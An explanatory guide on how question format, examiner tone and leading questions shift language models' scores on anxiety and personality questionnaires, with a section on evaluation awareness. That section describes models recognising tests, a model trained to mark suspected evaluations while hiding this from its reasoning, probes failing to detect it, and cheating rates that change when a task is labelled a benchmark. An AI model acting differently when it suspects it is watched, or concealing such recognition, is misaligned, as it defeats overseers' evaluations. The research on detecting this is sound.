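GPT-4o mini's drop of 8.15 points on the GAD-7 is a Cohen's d of 8.6, which would be implausibly large in a study of people. It is so large because O'Malley divides by the standard deviation between runs of one model, which is under one point. Dividing by the standard deviation between people, about 3.4 points, gives a drop of 2.4 standard deviations. That is still very large, but it is the figure to compare with Salecha and colleagues' results.

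O'Malley is candid that his design can't isolate recognition. Putting all the items together also lengthens the prompt, which may push the model towards a clinical way of writing. And it mixes items of different tone, which may pull answers towards the middle. There are signs of middle-of-the-scale answering in the one-item condition too. The models averaged 1.9 to 2.3 per item on the GAD-7 and 1.5 to 1.9 on the PHQ-9, where the middle is 1.5. This does not explain the AUDIT, on which no model answered near the middle. (O'Malley places the o1 models above the midpoint there, but the AUDIT runs to 40, so their totals of 12 and 13 are well below it.)

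The word "bias" is even more doubtful here than for the Big Five. The general population averages about 3 on both the GAD-7 and the PHQ-9, and 73.9 on the FANTASTIC. All four models moved closer to these averages when they saw the items together. O'Malley warns against relying on such comparisons, because a "random member of the public" has no stated age or sex. But if the purpose is to simulate a member of the public, the one-item condition gives the strange result, a public with moderate to severe anxiety. An examiner who splits up a questionnaire to hide it from the model may therefore get less realistic data.

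O'Malley tested only OpenAI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced them with newer ones. When a model refused an item, he ran it again until he had 100 complete results, so the scores come only from runs in which the model complied.

### Recognising a questionnaire and suspecting an evaluation

Salecha and colleagues measured whether a model can say that a set of items comes from a personality survey. This is narrower than their claim that models can infer when they are being evaluated. A model could recognise the GAD-7 but suppose that a worried user had pasted it in from a clinic's website. It could also suspect that somebody is testing its behaviour without recognising any particular instrument.

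In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to flag two kinds of remark in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. One was that a question looked like a test question, and the other was that someone was evaluating the model. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, test-question remarks appeared in 34.5 per cent of cases and evaluation remarks in none. On HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, test-question remarks appeared in only 0.5 per cent of cases and evaluation remarks in 14 per cent.

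Recognising a questionnaire and inferring that it is a safety check could change a model's score in different ways. A model that recognises the Big Five may give the sort of answers that usually follow Big Five items in its training text, while one that infers it is being checked for safety may answer in ways that make it look stable and harmless. Nobody has yet separated these two effects on a personality inventory. An examiner can at least ask the model separately where the statements come from and why somebody would be asking about them.

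Qwen also mentioned an evaluation in 9.5 per cent of WildChat conversations, which come from real users. Some of those users were probably testing the chatbot, but an examiner should still measure this baseline before treating a 10 per cent rate on a questionnaire as unusually high.

### Why silence does not prove ignorance

The simplest check is to search the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested. This gives a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent. Judged only by its reasoning, the newer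 model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

Donnelly and colleagues then deliberately trained a model to signal in its answers that it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They first trained Qwen on some 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave both the sign and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. When the prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, it put the sign in 99.7 per cent of its MMLU answers. Its reasoning mentioned a test question in 17 per cent of cases and never mentioned an evaluation.

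They used the sign to test methods for detecting recognition in a model's internal activity, including simple classifiers trained on that activity, a technique that translates it into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about it. None reliably identified the cases in which the sign would appear. Because the researchers trained the model not to mention that it recognised the test, the experiment can't measure how often ordinary models recognise a test silently. It does show that a reasoning trace with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model took a questionnaire for an ordinary request, even when combined with current methods for reading internal activity.

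### How often current models suspect a test

The newest models often suspect that they are being evaluated, at least in safety tests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives a figure from the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. It was probably convinced in fewer runs, since a model can consider the possibility without believing it.

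Anthropic uses a stricter measure for the same model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from the company's behavioural audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the company gives little idea of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how far. This effect matters more to an examiner than the rate of awareness, because recognising a test does not distort the results if the model answers as it otherwise would.

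Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which does not fit the assumption that models behave better when watched.

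The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases were only approximately matched with real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so recognition had not made the test useless for comparing models.

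None of these figures comes from a personality inventory. But the older models already identified one from five items, and a current model was probably trained on far more text about the Big Five than about any company's private safety tests. It seems safest to assume that a current model recognises any well-known questionnaire shown in full. The purpose of a Big Five item is also more obvious than that of a safety test. "I get nervous easily" is plainly about nerves, so the model is less likely to misjudge what the examiner is measuring.

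### Running the check

Four measurements together give a reasonable picture of whether a model recognises a particular test: how its answers change with the number of items per prompt, how they change when the prompt names the test, what it writes in its reasoning, and what it replies when asked afterwards.

The examiner should give the model the questionnaire with one item per prompt, with five or ten, and with all of them. Thirty runs of a 100-item inventory take 3,000 requests at one item each and 150 at twenty each, so the single-item condition costs the most. The examiner should then repeat the single-item and full versions with a sentence that names the test. The patterns below use invented neuroticism scores on a five-point scale.

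| One item, not told | All items, not told | One item, told | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Recognition moves the score |
| 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | The larger batch moves the score in some other way, such as through length or the neighbouring items |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | The announcement moves the score, and the model does not act on the full questionnaire unless told |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Either the model recognises even single items, or recognition makes no difference |

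The last pattern is the easiest to mistake for good news. Asking the model where a single item comes from helps to distinguish between the pattern's two explanations. For the second pattern, O'Malley suggests mixing the items with neutral filler questions to vary how obvious the test's purpose is while keeping the prompt the same length.

The effect of telling a model that it is being tested has to be measured again for each model version. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent, so checking only the earlier version would have misled an examiner. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls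 it very tentative.

The examiner should ask about recognition only after the model has answered all the statements, by copying the conversation and asking in the copy what the statements were for. The question should be open, because "Was this a personality test?" supplies the answer. The examiner should also include decoys, such as batches of small-talk questions. If a model answers "personality test" for 95 per cent of real batches and 40 per cent of decoys, much of its apparent recognition is a habit of giving that answer.

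Donnelly and colleagues point out that even a well-worded question may lead a model to recognise a test that it had not recognised while answering. The rate after asking may therefore be too high, while the rate of spontaneous mentions is likely to be too low. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 2.3 per cent for spontaneous mentions and 45.5 per cent after asking, so publishing both is more honest than choosing one.

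Examiners can keep runs with high recognition, because models that name the test can still score differently with different examiners. If the model is standing in for people, it should see the whole questionnaire and know what it is, as people normally do. If the score is meant to describe the model's default behaviour, the examiner should report the one-item and full-questionnaire scores side by side and give the gap between them as much prominence as either score.

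## Choosing the examiner's tone and the conversation before the test

In one experiment, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, yet their average scores ranged from 0 to 14 out of 21, depending on how the examiner had talked to them beforehand. Khadangi and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, ran this experiment as part of the study in which chatbots play the client in therapy. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, reported questionnaire scores and therapy transcripts. The July 2026 revision has four controlled experiments with 525 sessions in total.

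### Four interviews and one questionnaire

The team tested five products: two modes of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini. They interviewed each product five times in each of four styles, for a total of 25 sessions per style. Each session opened with a message that set out the roles. The examiner then asked 13 open questions, such as "What do you avoid thinking about?", interspersed with two unrelated tasks, a speed calculation and a summary of Cinderella. Next, the examiner gave the seven GAD-7 items one at a time. Finally, the examiner asked whether the model had recognised the test and could name it.

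| Style | What the opening message set up | Average GAD-7 | Sessions in the moderate or severe human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | The model is the client of a therapist it can "fully trust" | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | The model is a client who restates each answer in a "less catastrophic" way | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | The model is the respondent in a structured interview | 0.04 | 0% |
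| Distant | The model should say so if claiming feelings would mislead, and describe its design instead | 0.00 | 0% |

The 25 neutral sessions averaged 0.04 points per session, because 174 of the 175 answers were "not at all" and one was "several days". The warm sessions averaged 1.9 points per item, close to "more than half the days", and all three model families scored highest on worrying and trouble relaxing.

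In one distant session, the model declined all seven items. The stored data contained a zero for that session, but the team treated it as a missing score, so the distant average comes from 24 sessions.

### Warmth or the role of a patient

The warm and neutral sessions differed in much more than warmth, so they don't show that warmth makes chatbots report anxiety. The warm opening cast the model as a therapy client. The neutral one cast it as a "respondent", told it to avoid emotional reassurance and extra narrative, and asked for 6 to 10 sentences per answer instead of 8 to 12. The distant opening nearly dictated its result by inviting the model to say that it has no feelings. Both styles that produced high scores cast the model as a client and did not include that invitation.

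The cognitive therapy result also counts against one simple form of sycophancy, in which the model shows the improvement its therapist wants. After each of the 13 questions, the examiner asked the model to find a sweeping negative belief in its answer and replace it with something more balanced. The restated answers contained fewer distress themes (28 per cent fewer in one part of the paper and 37 per cent in another), but the models still scored slightly higher than in the warm sessions. They may have pleased the therapist in another way, by supplying the negative beliefs that this kind of therapy works on.

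A second experiment, with 200 sessions, does separate the examiner's warmth from the model's role. The model was either a therapy client or the subject of an ordinary autobiographical interview, and the examiner was either supportive or restrained. The conversation either continued from one question to the next or restarted for each question with the same opening message. Each of the eight combinations had 25 sessions.

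In these sessions, coders who did not see the condition labels marked the model's open answers for eleven themes. The outcome was the number of marks, with no GAD-7 at the end of the session. Six themes are emotional, such as shame and fear of replacement, and the other five are more technical, such as mentions of training or of the model's limits.

The therapy role raised the theme count by half a standard deviation (g = 0.50), and by more for ChatGPT (g = 1.32) and Gemini (g = 0.98). Warmth lowered the count slightly overall (g = −0.27, 95 per cent interval −0.55 to 0.01), but Gemini produced far fewer themes with a supportive interviewer than with a restrained one (g = −2.31).

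The count includes both emotional and technical themes, so Gemini's drop doesn't necessarily mean that it sounded less distressed. In the GAD-7 experiment, the warm style produced more emotional themes per answer than the neutral one (1.78 against 0.40) but fewer technical ones (1.99 against 2.54). A similar shift from technical to emotional themes could explain part of Gemini's drop.

If the examiner's role matters more than warmth, a model should still score high on the GAD-7 with a restrained therapist and low with a friendly magazine editor. The Luxembourg experiments did not test this, because the one that varied warmth and role separately left out the questionnaire. This seems the most useful experiment to run next, and the opening messages for it already exist.

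### A stable pattern or a part to play

Khadangi and colleagues think their experiments reveal a stable pattern in the models. In their account, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are predisposed to talk about training, evaluation, constraint and worth that depends on usefulness, and the framing of the conversation determines whether they express these themes as shame and fear or describe them technically. The researchers do not claim that the models feel anything.

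The competing explanation is that a model plays whatever role the prompt gives it. The team acknowledges that training text contains many therapy stories that a model can draw on. A model cast as a therapy client and asked about its "earliest days" can easily describe its training as a childhood and its evaluators as strict parents, as Gemini did.

The team writes that if the therapy role is driving the answers, the answers should change sharply when the examiner removes the role, the clinical language or the first person. The GAD-7 score did, falling from 13.1 to 0.04. The evidence for a stable pattern therefore comes from the themes, which changed less.

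Clearing the conversation before every question hardly changed the total number of themes (g = 0.13), which is good evidence that the models don't need a long conversation to build up a story of distress. The conversation still mattered a little, since themes increased by 0.044 per question when it continued and decreased by 0.037 when it was cleared. The result can't rule out role-playing, because every fresh conversation began with the message that assigned the role.

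The team also stresses that first answers contained the same number of themes, 2.33, in both conditions. But the first question is the same prompt in a new conversation either way, so only chance could have made these answers differ.

The last question in that experiment was which themes the model noticed repeating in "the earlier conversation". In the cleared condition there was no earlier conversation, but the models still produced 75 per cent as many themes as they did with one. Those themes could come from a stable pattern or from a habit of supplying whatever the question presupposes.

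In a third experiment, the examiner interrupted 75 of 100 therapy sessions after the fifth question and let the other 25 continue for comparison. In one version of the interruption, the examiner gave an authoritative summary in which the client felt no shame or fear and did not see evaluation as punishment. The themes did not decrease (g = 0.29, interval −0.27 to 0.85). This looks like the best evidence for a stable pattern, since a model that simply followed the prompt should have dropped the story. However, the examiner's next question was what the client does "when you feel under pressure", and the model was still playing the client. The summary also named shame, fear and punishment, which the team concedes may have kept those ideas in the conversation.

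In another version, the model was told not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as memories, and the number of themes per answer then fell by 0.67. Gemini accounted for much of this drop, and there were only five sessions per condition.

The fourth experiment changed how the models were allowed to talk, again with 25 sessions per condition:

- A ban on words such as "training" and "alignment" cut explicit training talk from 17.1 to 1.1 per cent of answers. Shame stayed where it was (42.3 per cent before, 44.0 after), and so did the client role.
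- An instruction to speak unemotionally in the third person, as "the model", removed shame from all 175 answers. Explicit mentions of training remained in 60 per cent of them, and the total number of themes barely changed.
- Permission to reject talk of feelings produced disclaimers in 98.9 per cent of answers and no refusals.
- A workplace performance review, with no therapist or client, produced about as many themes as therapy did (g = 0.41, not statistically significant), and many more for Grok (g = 1.60).

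The performance review is the team's main reason for thinking that the pattern also appears outside therapy. But its opening message asked the model which failures it worries about and how it handles pressure, which invited some of the same themes. Other themes are true of chatbots, because companies train and evaluate them and limit what they say. A truthful answer to most of these questions would therefore score on several of the technical themes.

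The team's written conclusions are stronger than its published scorecard supports. Of ten tests, the scorecard rates nine as consistent with the stable pattern. For role-playing, it rates three as consistent, seven as mixed or undecided, and none as inconsistent. Yet the team concludes that the role account "cannot explain" several of these results, including the performance review, which the scorecard lists as consistent with role-playing. The stable-pattern account is also harder to contradict, because it allows the framing to change how the pattern comes out and so can fit a result whether the answers change or stay the same.

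Both accounts may be partly right. The models return to the same facts about themselves under many framings, but the emotional tone of their answers depends on the role they have been given, and the GAD-7 measures only that tone. Even an examiner who fully accepts the team's reading should expect an anxiety score to depend on the interview before the test.

The news site The Decoder gave a different reason not to take the stories at face value. Gemini told its therapist that it would rather be useless than wrong, but language models often fail to say when they don't know something.

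Orne's method of asking some people to pretend would test the role-playing account more directly. The examiner could tell a model to play an anxious client, give it the GAD-7, and compare its item-by-item answers with those from the warm interview. If the two sets of answers match, role-playing could explain the interview results.

*MindShift* (2025) contains persona descriptions, graded by strength, that could be used for this. The weak anxious persona is "often anxious, moody and unsure of myself", and the strong one also has low self-esteem and feels different from other people. The negative version needs replacing because it describes a careless, rude and cynical person instead of a calm one.

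### Emotional text before a test

A model's anxiety score can also change without an interview. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the state form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. The form has 20 statements about how one feels right now, such as "I am tense", and total scores range from 20 to 80. The team sent each statement in a separate request and, in some conditions, put a text of about 300 words before it. They ran the experiments between November 2023 and March 2024, so the model is old.

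With no text beforehand, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which counts as low anxiety in people. After first-person accounts of traumatic events it averaged 67.8, well into the high range. When a relaxation exercise followed the trauma text, the average was 44.4. The control texts, one on two-chamber legislatures and one from a vacuum cleaner manual, had much less effect in either direction. So the emotional content changed the scores, not simply the presence of a long text.

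The team uses "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the answers, but even as a metaphor it may overstate what they show. The trauma texts were written in the first person, as if by the victim. A model that reads "I" in an account of an ambush and then the test item "I am tense" may be answering for the narrator. The instructions did ask about the model's current state, but testing it with third-person versions of the same stories would show how much of the rise in scores depends on the first-person narration.

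The five stories also had different effects, though the team had matched them for style and length. The road accident produced an average score of 61.6 and the military story 77.2. Across the five runs reported for each story, differences between stories account for 84 per cent of the variation (826 of a total sum of squares of 987), and the rest comes from differences between runs of the same story. Testing only the accident story would have underestimated the average effect of a trauma text by about six points, however many times it was run.

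Khadangi and colleagues used only one opening message for each interviewing style. They got the score of 13.1 after one warm script, and another equally warm script might produce 9 or 17.

Models also differ in how they respond to emotion. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared chatbots' advice to simulated patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, some anxious about a rupture and others about the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85 per cent of its answers to patients who feared a rupture and 40 per cent of its answers to those who feared the treatment. GPT-5.4 offered almost no empathy to either group. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with empathy less often when the patient feared a rupture (28 per cent against 48) but offered more validation later in the answer. The study wasn't a psychological test, but it suggests that an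 examiner can't assume tone will affect one model the way it affects another.

Politeness is separate from warmth, though the two are easily confounded. A neutral examiner can say "please" and "thank you", and a warm one can leave them out. If only the warm script is polite, a difference in scores could come from either the warmth or the politeness.

### One item per prompt or the whole questionnaire

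The December 2025 version of the Luxembourg study compared two ways of giving the questionnaires to models that were already playing the client. Its table gives a single figure for each score in each product mode and doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

| Product and mode | GAD-7, one item per prompt | GAD-7, whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
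| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT's drop is in the same direction as O'Malley's results with older OpenAI models. Gemini's scores rose instead, and more than doubled in its fast mode. So an examiner can't assume that the format that best hides the test also gives the highest symptom scores.

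Khadangi and colleagues explain the drops by saying that ChatGPT and Grok recognised the whole questionnaire, named it and then deliberately gave healthy answers. Their later experiment suggests that recognition alone doesn't explain the drops. The models received the items one at a time and still averaged 13.1 on the GAD-7 after the warm interview, even though they identified the test in every session when asked afterwards. Some may not have recognised it while answering, however. Seeing all the items together may have a further effect, such as making the task look like a form to fill in instead of a question from a therapist. The text of the December version attributes ChatGPT's moderate and severe scores mainly to the whole-questionnaire format, but its own table and abstract contradict this.

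The Penn State Worry Questionnaire gives a better idea of what the healthy answers mean. It has 16 items rated from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. ChatGPT with extended thinking scored 80 when given one item per prompt and 16 when given the whole questionnaire at once. Five of the items are reverse-keyed and describe a person who does not worry, so a model that dismissed every item with a 1 would score 11 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 36. To reach 16, ChatGPT had to reject all the statements about worrying and fully endorse the ones about not worrying. It was presenting itself as calm rather than saying that the questions don't apply to it.

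### Whether a score of zero is a baseline

A neutral interview does not necessarily measure a model more accurately than a warm one. A score of zero on the GAD-7, for example, is hard to interpret because all seven items describe symptoms. A model would score zero whether it answered "not at all" because it feels calm, because the questions make no sense for software, or because it learned in post-training to deny having feelings.

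The wording makes the second possibility quite likely. The script for this experiment asked about "the last 2 weeks" and did not use the team's earlier rewording for chatbots, so "not at all" may have been literally true.

There are also signs that models are trained to deny having feelings. When they were allowed to reject talk of feelings, they did so in almost every answer. But if a model denies or reports feelings depending on which it is invited to do, we have no reason to treat either answer as the real one. A score of zero also differs from the general population's average of about 3.

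Statements about calm can help distinguish between some of these explanations. Half of the 20 statements on the form that Ben-Zion and colleagues used describe feeling calm or content, and the scorer reverses the scores for those. Answering "not at all" to everything would give 10 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 50, in the high anxiety range. GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no emotional text, so it did not answer "not at all" to everything. An examiner using the GAD-7 could add a few unscored questions such as "How often have you felt at ease?" If the model also answers zero to those, its zeros on worry probably mean "not applicable".

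Claude's response was easier to interpret because it did not give a number. It turned the conversation to the researchers' own wellbeing and declined to answer the questionnaires as reports of an inner life. According to The Decoder, it treated the therapy questions as jailbreaks, or attempts to talk it out of its safety training. Khadangi and colleagues use the refusal as a comparison case to show that training can keep a chatbot from telling a therapy client's story at all. If they had recorded the refusal as a zero, Claude would have looked like the calmest of the four. They also left Claude out of the controlled experiments, which therefore don't show whether a different interviewing style would have changed its response.

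The right score to use depends on its purpose. The neutral score fairly describes how a chatbot comes across to someone who questions it matter-of-factly. But the team warns that a company testing a mental health chatbot only this way would miss what its users see, since they are likely to be emotional and may be kind to it. The warm condition is closer to real use for such a product, although few users will ask the chatbot to be their patient.

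### Crossing tone with wording

To measure the effect of tone, an examiner has to keep the rest of the opening message the same, including the role, the length of the answers, and any advice about discussing feelings. If the examiner also wants to study the role, it should be a separate factor, with a warm and a restrained version of each role. Another condition replaces the opening conversation with an emotionally flat one of the same length, as the vacuum cleaner manual did for GPT-4. This shows whether a long conversation alone changes the score.

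Each tone also needs several scripts, because the trauma stories showed how much two texts with the same intention can differ. Researchers should also test each tone with several wordings of the items. If warmth raises the score only with the original GAD-7 wording, the model may be reacting to a famous questionnaire in a therapy setting rather than reporting more anxiety in general.

Suppose an examiner compares three tones and four wordings of the GAD-7. For each tone she writes ten scripts and uses each script once with every wording. This takes 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 sessions, which she runs in random order, each in a new conversation. All the numbers below are invented.

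| Tone | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 12 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Neutral | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Distant | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The variation due to tone is the average squared distance between the three tone averages and the overall average of 7:

(5² + 1² + 4²) / 3 = 14

The same calculation for the four wordings gives (1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.5. Adding a tone effect to a wording effect doesn't exactly reproduce the averages in the table. For example, warm sessions with wording A should average 12 + 6 − 7 = 11, but they average 12. The squares of these gaps average 0.5 over the twelve combinations. This is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of tone depends on the wording. Part of it is chance, since each combination has only ten sessions. Finally, suppose that the variance among sessions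 with the same tone and wording averages 4, which includes the differences between scripts.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 14 | 70% |
| Wording | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| Tone and wording together | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Scripts and chance | 4 | 20% |
| Total | 20 | 100% |

Tone explains 70 per cent of the variation here, and its effect is similar for all four wordings. If the effect had differed much between wordings, the examiner would have to report it separately for each one.

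The 70 per cent depends on which tones she included. If she drops the warm condition, the variance due to tone falls to 2.25 and the total to 8.5, so tone explains only 26 per cent, even though the model has not changed. Adding an extreme tone, such as a hostile examiner, could raise the share. The gap between the warm and neutral averages is 6 points whatever other tones she includes, so she should publish it next to the percentage, along with the scripts.

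## Testing whether the model follows the examiner's expectations

An examiner can use a neutral tone and still reveal which answer she expects. "Does it trouble you that you forget every conversation?" is as polite as "What do you think about not remembering past conversations?", but the first suggests an answer.

An examiner's expectations can distort a model's score in two ways. Her questions can push the model towards an answer, much as the student experimenters' voices pushed Rosenthal's volunteers towards high or low ratings. She can also ask a fair question, get an ambiguous reply, and read it as the answer she expected. A better script reduces the first problem but not the second, which requires a scorer who doesn't know what the examiner expected.

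### Leading questions and ambiguous answers

The same question can lean in either direction:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Leading, towards distress | Does it trouble you that you forget every conversation? |
| Neutral | What, if anything, do you think about not remembering past conversations? |
| Counter-leading, towards calm | Is it a relief to start every conversation fresh? |

The counter-leading question is as biased as the leading one. An examiner asks both, in separate conversations, to see how much the answers change. If the model says it is troubled by forgetting in one and relieved by it in the other, she has learned how easily it agrees but very little about its actual view.

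Neutral questions are hard to write. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, includes the sample interview question "How do you feel about your lack of long-horizon memory?" "How do you feel" presupposes a feeling, and "lack" implies that something is missing. Even if each question is neutral, an examiner who says "tell me more" after gloomy answers and moves on after cheerful ones will collect more gloomy answers.

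The same card contains an answer that two people could easily score differently. When asked about its uncertain nature, the model described "something that functions like resistance. Not distress exactly". A second model, acting as judge, read this as curiosity and gave it only 1.2 out of 10 for emotional expression. But a probe, a simple classifier that looks for emotion concepts in the model's internal activity, registered depression-related concepts two standard deviations above their average. Examiners could cite the probe as evidence of hidden distress or the judge as evidence of calm, depending on which they expected. Anthropic warns that its probes respond to emotions attached to any character in the text, so the probe doesn't settle whether the model was distressed.

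### Leading interviewers in the Mythos Preview assessment

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to interview Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its memory and its lack of a say in its training. Anthropic ran around 50 interviews on each, about 850 in all, and told the interviewers to vary their style and persona. After each interview, Mythos Preview gave its considered view and rated its feelings on a seven-point scale. It chose "mildly negative" in 43.2 per cent of answers, neutral in 20.9 per cent and "mildly positive" in 33.8 per cent.

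In further interviews to test for interviewer bias, Anthropic told one set of interviewers to lead the model in a positive direction and another to lead it in a negative one, then took the difference between the average ratings. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as "somewhat swayed", though the model usually kept its core position and objected when the interviewer seemed too biased. Later Claude models were harder to sway than earlier ones such as Opus 4 and 4.1.

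This design is good and unusually easy to run, because a company can instruct a thousand interviewers to be biased more easily than Rosenthal could mislead thirty students. Its weakness is that a small gap can mean either that the model has a settled view or that it notices the pressure and compensates for it, as Orne saw volunteers do when the purpose of a study was too obvious. Comparing both sets with ordinary interviews helps tell these apart. If both leading interviewers get ratings close to the ordinary ones, the view is probably settled. If the positive interviewer gets lower ratings than the ordinary one, the model is overcorrecting.

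Anthropic also had a judge model rate how well the answers agreed across interviews on the same topic. The average was above 8, which meant "highly consistent", but memorised answers would also be consistent. Opus 4.6 began 54 per cent of its answers to questions about its circumstances with the same five words. Mythos Preview, the newer model, repeated itself much less, with no five-word sequence in more than 8 per cent of its answers, so memorisation is a weaker explanation for its consistency.

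In a separate check, the researchers rewrote 90 questions about the model's circumstances in a positive way and used the probes to compare the model's internal activity just before it answered each version. The sadness reading halved from 0.014 to 0.007, and the joy reading rose from −0.004 to 0. Both the starting readings and the changes are small compared with the readings for users in distress, which were 0.043 for sadness and −0.028 for joy.

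The largest effects came from a different experiment, in which the model chose between two situations. In one, Anthropic makes a change for the model's benefit, such as giving it a way to form lasting relationships with users. In the other, the model does something mildly helpful, such as saving a user a few hours. One version of the prompt only asked which the model preferred. Another first said that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and another added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

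| Model | Plain question | Welfare team named | Note about training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The figures are the share of choices in which the model preferred the change for its own benefit. (Anthropic's text gives the 83 and 91 per cent for Mythos Preview in both orders. The table uses the order that matches the other two models.)

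Naming the welfare team, which told the model who was asking and what they cared about, shifted Mythos Preview's answers by 24 percentage points. Yet when Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, only 8 per cent of the model's answers differed from its majority answer. Those variations therefore missed the cue that had the largest effect. All the framings that Anthropic gives figures for also push the answers in the same direction. To see how far the figure can fall, Anthropic could have added a note saying that models tend to overstate their welfare concerns because human writing is full of complaints.

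Anthropic's researchers also interviewed the model three times by hand, after giving it internal documents and a draft of the assessment. It mostly agreed with the findings, but objected to the description of its hedging as excessive. Its agreement is weak evidence for the findings because it had just read them. The objection is more informative because it contradicted what the examiners had written. At the end of each interview, the researchers asked whether the model shared the concerns raised in the other two. This is a leading question, but it helps to rank the concerns.

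### What Eleos AI Research found

Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might have welfare, independently assessed Mythos Preview for the same card. Its staff conducted 259 manual interviews with two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. They found the model "significantly less suggestible than Opus 4" on topics related to AI welfare.

Opus 4 is a weak standard for comparison, since it was one of the models most easily swayed in Anthropic's own tests. Eleos also reports that the model usually professes uncertainty about whether it is conscious, but tends to give a qualified "yes" when pressed for a more definite answer. The pressing may have revealed an opinion that the hedging concealed, or it may have led the model to treat "I don't know" as the wrong answer. Pressing just as hard for a "no" in other conversations would help to separate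 these explanations.

Eleos concluded that the model's reports closely matched the section on Claude's nature in the constitution, the document Anthropic uses in training to describe the character it wants. This suggests another source of expectancy, because a model can resist every interviewer's expectations and still give the answers its developer wrote down beforehand. Anthropic notes that Claude's ratings of its own situation rose sharply at about the time it made the constitution a large part of training, with Opus 4.5, though it doesn't claim that one caused the other.

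*The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* makes this objection to welfare interviews in general, comparing them to a pastry chef asking the croissant he baked whether it is flaky. Eleos's founder, Robert Long, also has doubts. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he recalls Claude describing loneliness between conversations and says there are reasons to wonder, "Do you really, though?"

### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

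For the same card, an outside psychiatrist talked to an early version of Mythos Preview for about 20 hours, using a psychodynamic approach that looks for unconscious conflicts behind what a person says. The psychiatrist held three or four half-hour sessions a week, grouped into blocks totaling four to six hours. Each block was one continuous conversation, so the model could see everything said earlier in the block but nothing from previous blocks. The assessment therefore rests on about four separate conversations.

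The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy" personality whose main concerns were being alone, uncertainty about its identity, and a need to perform and earn its worth. The last concern resembles a theme that Khadangi and colleagues found in other companies' chatbots, that worth depends on usefulness. Perhaps models share this pattern, or perhaps therapists ask questions that lead to it. The psychiatrist also reported, as a clinical observation, that Claude was "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word", but an examiner's expectations would also have the most effect on a model this attentive.

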